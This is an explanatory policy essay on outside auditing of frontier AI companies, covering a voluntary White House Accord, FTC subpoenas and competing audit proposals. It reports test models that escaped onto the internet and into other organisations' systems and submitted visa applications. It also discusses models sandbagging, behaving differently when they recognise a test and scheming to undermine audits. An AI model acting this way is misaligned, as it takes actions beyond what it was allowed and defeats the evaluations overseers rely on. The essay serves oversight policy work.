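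The Hugging Face hack was one of several incidents that preceded the Accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. The companies reported these incidents even though they were embarrassing, so their self-reporting has some value. But outsiders can't tell how many incidents the companies missed or didn't disclose.

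The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accepted that the measures might eventually become law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a start".

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. After that incident, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

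### Hiring the auditor before writing the standard

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the dates below, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
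| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review whether the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The promises set no date for the auditor's first report and don't include publishing one. The board committee's meeting is only an aim, and the auditor is unlikely to have much to tell the committee by January, when the standards will be brand new.

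Hiring an auditor before the standard is written can be sensible, because planning a complicated assessment takes months and an experienced auditor can warn when a proposed standard would be impossible to check. But the auditor may then help write the standard and assess the company against it, which is a conflict of interest. Even without that conflict, an auditor hired before the standard exists has little basis for objecting if the company makes it easy to meet.

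These standards are also "internal", so each of the six companies may end up with a different one. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices, but with no deadline. Until they agree on common standards, two clean audit reports could mean very different things, as two clean SOC 2 reports can.

Even the auditor's job is unclear. In September the companies agreed to an assessment of whether their controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes them hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring would need continuing access to models, including unreleased ones. An assessment of controls could consist of a few weeks of interviews and document review, so the companies will be tempted to interpret the job that way.

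The Accord also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. It doesn't set qualifications, define independence or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but she is right about the gap. QSAs, 3PAOs and C3PAOs all needed approval before they could assess anyone, and even that didn't make them reliable.

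Desai divides the necessary skills between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance firms, which know how to test a company's controls and evidence. METR and Apollo belong to the first group and accounting firms to the second. A useful audit would probably need both kinds of firm, but there are few good technical evaluators. A company that wanted an easy audit could hire an accounting firm that knows little about AI and give it a narrow scope.

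Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for the audit, as in most of the security schemes. The Accord does not provide for anyone to check the auditor's work.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can demand answers that the Accord's auditors can only request. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

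The FTC doesn't need a new AI law because it is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could give voluntary promises some legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls when the auditor had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, much as some defence contractors have had to pay under the False Claims Act over false security scores. Vague promises are harder to enforce because a statement like "We take safety seriously" is nearly impossible to prove false, and several of the Accord's commitments are not much more specific.

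The investigation and the Accord also involve the same official. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump chose the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead the Super Intelligence Force, and Ferguson attended the December meeting as one of its vice chairs. The companies have good reason to keep their promises to a man whose agency is investigating two of them. But if one of those companies misleads the public about its new auditor, Ferguson's agency will have to decide whether to act against an arrangement he helped negotiate.

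## Designing outside assessment for frontier AI

How much an outside auditor can establish about an AI company depends on what the company claims. Today, a competent auditor with good access could check most of a claim that the company's model weights are safe from theft, and much of a claim that it followed its own safety framework. Nobody can yet check whether a new model is safe enough to release, at least not to a standard that most experts would accept.

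### Are the weights secure?

Security assessors already handle claims much like an AI company's claim that its model weights are protected from theft. An auditor can check whether any former employee can still copy the weights, and can have testers try to steal a dummy file from the same storage. Leading AI companies already buy some conventional security assessments. Homewood, Williams and colleagues note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls.

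Such certificates may be little evidence that a model's weights are secure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that ordinary security audits are mature, but checks on protections specific to AI are far less developed. They warn that a company may guard its public product well while leaving the computers that store its weights comparatively exposed. An accurate audit of the product alone would then miss the company's most valuable asset. A thief who has the weights can also run the model without the product's safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

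An auditor can check whether the company has blocked USB ports and whether copying a large amount of data sets off an alarm. She can't promise that a determined government won't get in, or that an employee won't carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

### Did the company follow its own framework?

Here the auditor's work resembles a SOC 2 examination, because she compares what the company did with what it wrote in its framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company can therefore pass a compliance review honestly even if its framework is weak.

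Vague wording makes even compliance hard to check. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It would comply whether or not it asked anyone. If the framework instead required two outside biologists to review any model that scored above a set level, an auditor could ask for their names and reports.

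Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise into specific controls before the review. In their mock example, a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The promise becomes five yes-or-no questions, including whether two people are assigned to monitor the safety case and whether someone reviews the threats every quarter. These questions are easy to audit, but a company could answer yes to all five and still have an inaccurate safety case.

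### Is the model safe enough to release?

Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted audit criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. PCI DSS requires shops to make stored card numbers unreadable, but no comparable standard sets how much help a model may give a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, or how sure the company must be that the model stays within that limit. Two auditors could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

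The tests are also immature. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a three-week audit, the auditors "found no evidence" that the system could reliably assist with novel attacks. A hurried reader could mistake this for a finding that the system can't do so.

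The product may also change after the test. A company can connect the model to a new tool or loosen a filter in an afternoon. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out if other software splits it into harmless-looking steps.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas factory smoke doesn't change when someone measures it. Test questions often look unlike ordinary use, and a model may have learned to tell them apart. It could then behave better than usual, or do worse than it can on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. A second tester who repeats the test may get the same misleading result, so a back-check helps much less here than it did with pollution readings.

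Auditors can make tests more realistic, keep the questions secret from the company, and look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, but none of these methods is reliable enough to rule it out. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. Eleven months have passed since then, so an auditor hired now shouldn't assume that AI systems are still incapable of it.

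### One audit before a release

Suppose a company's framework requires 40 tests on the final version of a model, and the company hires an auditor to confirm that it ran them. The auditor has three weeks and can read the test logs, interview a few employees, and send the model questions.

She starts by comparing the version number in each log with the version the company plans to release. Thirty-seven match, but the other three, all from biology tests, show a version from before the last round of training. This is a clear breach of the framework, and she finds it in an afternoon.

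Checking the results takes longer, so the assessor reruns eight of the 40 tests, chosen at random. If the company recorded the wrong result for three of the 40, she has about a 50% chance of missing all three.

She also can't see logs that the company didn't give her. Suppose the model completes a dangerous task in 70% of attempts. If the company ran the test five times, there was an 83% chance that the model failed at least once, and the company could have kept only the log of a failed run. Complete records of the company's computer use might reveal the other runs, but a three-week audit is unlikely to include those records.

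An outside assessor may not learn that employees have already used the model for a month, or that one large customer will get a version with weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". An employee could tell the assessor, but Homewood and colleagues list reasons for staff to keep quiet, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the money they stand to make if the release goes well.

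Four days before the launch, the assessor drafts a report saying that the company didn't run three required tests on the final model. The company replies that the last round of training affected only the model's tone, and it proposes a different sentence: "The company completed all 40 tests, with minor differences in configuration." That is arguably true, but most readers wouldn't realize that it described a breach.

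The auditor's firm would like to audit the next model too, and needs the company's permission to see it. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors in this position may soften their conclusions to protect their access. It would help if the auditor and the company had agreed in advance what counts as a failure and how the report would describe it. Brundage and colleagues would also put the company's objections on record, with the auditor's reply. The company could then argue that the three tests didn't matter, but the finding would stay on record.

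The company could also rerun the three tests, which might take a few days. It has good reason to do so if the launch depends on her report, but very little reason if the report comes out a month after the launch.

### Four proposals

The main proposals differ in how much the assessor sees and who is in charge.

| Proposal | Main backers | Assessor's access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reviews | Homewood and colleagues | From organisation charts up to models and code | The company |
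| Frontier AI audits | Brundage and colleagues | From tests of one system up to continuous access to the whole company | The company at first, someone else at the higher levels |
| Licensed private verifiers | Fathom, some state and federal legislators | Depends on the law; ongoing oversight in one federal draft | Probably the company |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act | That of an insider | Probably taxpayers |

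**Compliance reviews** are the easiest to start, because a company can commission one without a new law. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning them. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including law firms and consultants. They favour one of the Big Four accounting firms, which have experience running compliance reviews and handling secrets but know little about frontier AI. An AI testing firm such as METR could provide that expertise as a subcontractor.

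They describe three versions of the review. In the "minimalist" one, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold any release until the result is in. The middle version takes place every year, adds an AI testing firm, and also covers internal procedures and includes staff interviews. The company publishes the overall result, sends a summary to government bodies and important customers, and delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas. The "comprehensive" version also covers the models themselves, and the company publishes the summary.

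Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two versions in their first review. The minimalist version would be worth very little, because it gives the public less information than a SOC 2 report gives a customer. A company that bought it could still truthfully say it had hired an outside reviewer.

Frontier AI audits would examine the whole company, including unreleased models, computing hardware and how managers make decisions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance.

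| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Several systems in more depth, internal records, staff across the company | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
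| 3 | Several years | Every model, and authority to examine anything | Sabotage of the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend Level 1 audits for every frontier company and, soon, Level 2 audits for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. They estimate that Level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and Level 3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested quickly.

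The levels are useful because auditors would have to state in each report how far they relied on the company's word. At Level 1 they rely on it heavily, so the audit is still partly self-attestation. Some of the paper's 48 authors are from METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get some of the auditing work.

**Licensed private verifiers** are the option state legislators favour most. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the idea's main advocate, describes a system in which the government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve and licensed expert organisations compete to check them. Companies that opt in get a "trusted signal" and more certainty about their legal position. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license the verifiers. According to Fathom, a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the attorneys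 general of the US and participating states, who could go to court.

The states have moved cautiously. One version of a Virginia bill would have had a state agency license the verifiers (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), but the law the governor signed in April only orders a study (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot.

California went further in September with two laws. One sets criteria for designating verifiers, and the other creates a register of AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only people on the register may audit the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. By then the six companies that signed the White House Accord should have had auditors for two years.

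**Government evaluators inside companies** are part of the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues point out that US regulators already embed staff to oversee nuclear power plants and the most important financial institutions. An evaluator who is in the building every day is much more likely to hear about discarded test runs than an auditor who visits for three weeks.

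### Who picks the auditor, and who checks her work

Compliance reviews and most versions of licensed verification would probably let the client choose and pay its auditor. That arrangement worked badly in Gujarat, even though the auditors there were certified.

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating a draft federal bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. This would stop companies from paying more for a favourable result, but a strict evaluator could still lose the next contract.

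The small number of clients makes it harder for an auditor to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues say that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the Accord would get 16.7% of its income from each if they all paid the same.

It would be better for a licensing body to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies. Brundage and colleagues list a levy among several options without choosing one, but they say that by Level 3 the money must come from someone other than the company being audited. Gujarat's results suggest making that change at Level 1, before auditors and companies get used to companies paying their auditors directly.

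Brundage and colleagues have the strongest proposal for back-checks. They want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would work well for checking version numbers and former employees' accounts. Homewood and colleagues rely more on the reviewer's reputation and on the company choosing a reviewer carefully. Government evaluators would need checking too, since they could grow friendly with the company staff they work beside or hope for a job at the company.

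Access to live systems matters because the model an auditor tests may not be the one customers use. Level 2 includes checking that the two match, but a Level 1 auditor may have to rely on the company's assurance that they do. An embedded evaluator could check at any time if the law gave her access to the production systems.

Brundage and colleagues want the board to get the full report and the public to get a summary in a standard format that the auditor confirms is fair. A standard format would make it easier to spot copied or evasive reports. Spotting them was nearly impossible with SOC 2 until Delve's files leaked.

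### Lying to the auditor, and refusing a release

To deter lying, a law could require an AI company to sign a statement as specific as MORSECORP's posted score, and punish the company if the statement was false. For example, the company could be required to sign the statement "we ran all 40 tests on the released version and gave the auditor every result".

Some proposals would instead reward companies for taking part. Brundage and colleagues warn that protecting a developer from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. South Korea's discount on fines for certified companies carried a similar risk. A company that misleads its verifier should lose any legal benefit that licensed verification brings. By contrast, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which should make them more eager to learn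 about problems early.

Auditors also need some protection, because a company might sue them if its share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues propose shielding auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices.

The proposals differ most on who could stop a release. Under a compliance review, the company decides. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies".

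The GCC High review suggests another weakness in that test. FedRAMP's reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether Microsoft's product was secure. They didn't find that it was about to cause a disaster. If a government has to prove imminent danger, a company that hands over fewer documents becomes harder to stop. Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason.

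Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. A big advantage is that the regulator could refuse a license before millions of people and several government departments depended on the model. Such a law would need a strict definition of "release", though, because FedRAMP also had an approval process, and agencies adopted GCC High while it was still under way.

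The people who run a voluntary scheme can't withhold anything from a company that doesn't take part. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits against government standards.

### Objections

Cost was a major reason CMMC failed, but it is a much weaker objection to outside assessment of frontier AI companies. A small defence contractor with $5 million in sales would have spent about 2% of a year's revenue on its first outside assessment. An AI company at California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.2% on a $1 million Level 2 audit. Small AI companies would find the cost harder to bear, which is a reason to exempt them from the expensive levels.

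Delay is a more serious problem. A Level 2 audit takes months, and a company that waits while its rivals release new models could lose customers. Brundage and colleagues would review what changes slowly, such as management and security, once or twice a year, and use shorter checks for each release. That should remove most of the waiting but not all of it, because a check that can never delay a launch gives the company little reason to fix what the auditor finds.

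Companies also reasonably worry about trade secrets. Any auditor with access to the weights could leak them or have their laptop hacked by a spy. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though probably few of those third parties were auditors. Banks and defence companies manage the risk by having auditors work on site, on monitored machines, and by splitting sensitive material among the auditors.

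Technology may eventually let outside testers examine a frontier model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Many of the other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding such shares, making everyone else on the team disclose theirs, and training academics to do some of the work.

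The supply of qualified auditors won't grow much by 31 December. The shortage is less severe in security, where many firms already know how to test a network. New auditors could therefore start by checking whether companies secure their model weights and keep their written promises, and leave judging whether a model is safe to the few people equipped to attempt it.

Critics can also reasonably fear false reassurance, since the public may assume a company's models are safe if it says it passed an audit. Stating the level of assurance should help careful readers, and Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse when the system changes significantly. But many readers will probably look only at the seal, as they do with SOC 2 badges. The safest course may be to ban companies from advertising an audit without linking to a summary of what the auditor didn't examine.

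Computer security is mostly a sound guide to AI for the claim about weights, since a departed researcher's open account is as useful to a thief as a departed payroll engineer's. The lesson about who pays the auditor also seems to apply to AI, because the evidence for it comes from outside computer security, in pollution, bonds and factory inspections.

The objection holds for the decision to release a model. Security assessors check for known safeguards, and no list of safeguards is known to make a powerful model safe. There are also too few frontier companies for a trial like Gujarat's, so it will be very hard to learn which kind of audit works best. Drug approval may be a closer comparison, because the maker must produce evidence before selling a drug. The US made that approval compulsory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. But unlike a drug, a model can change after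 approval and may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use.
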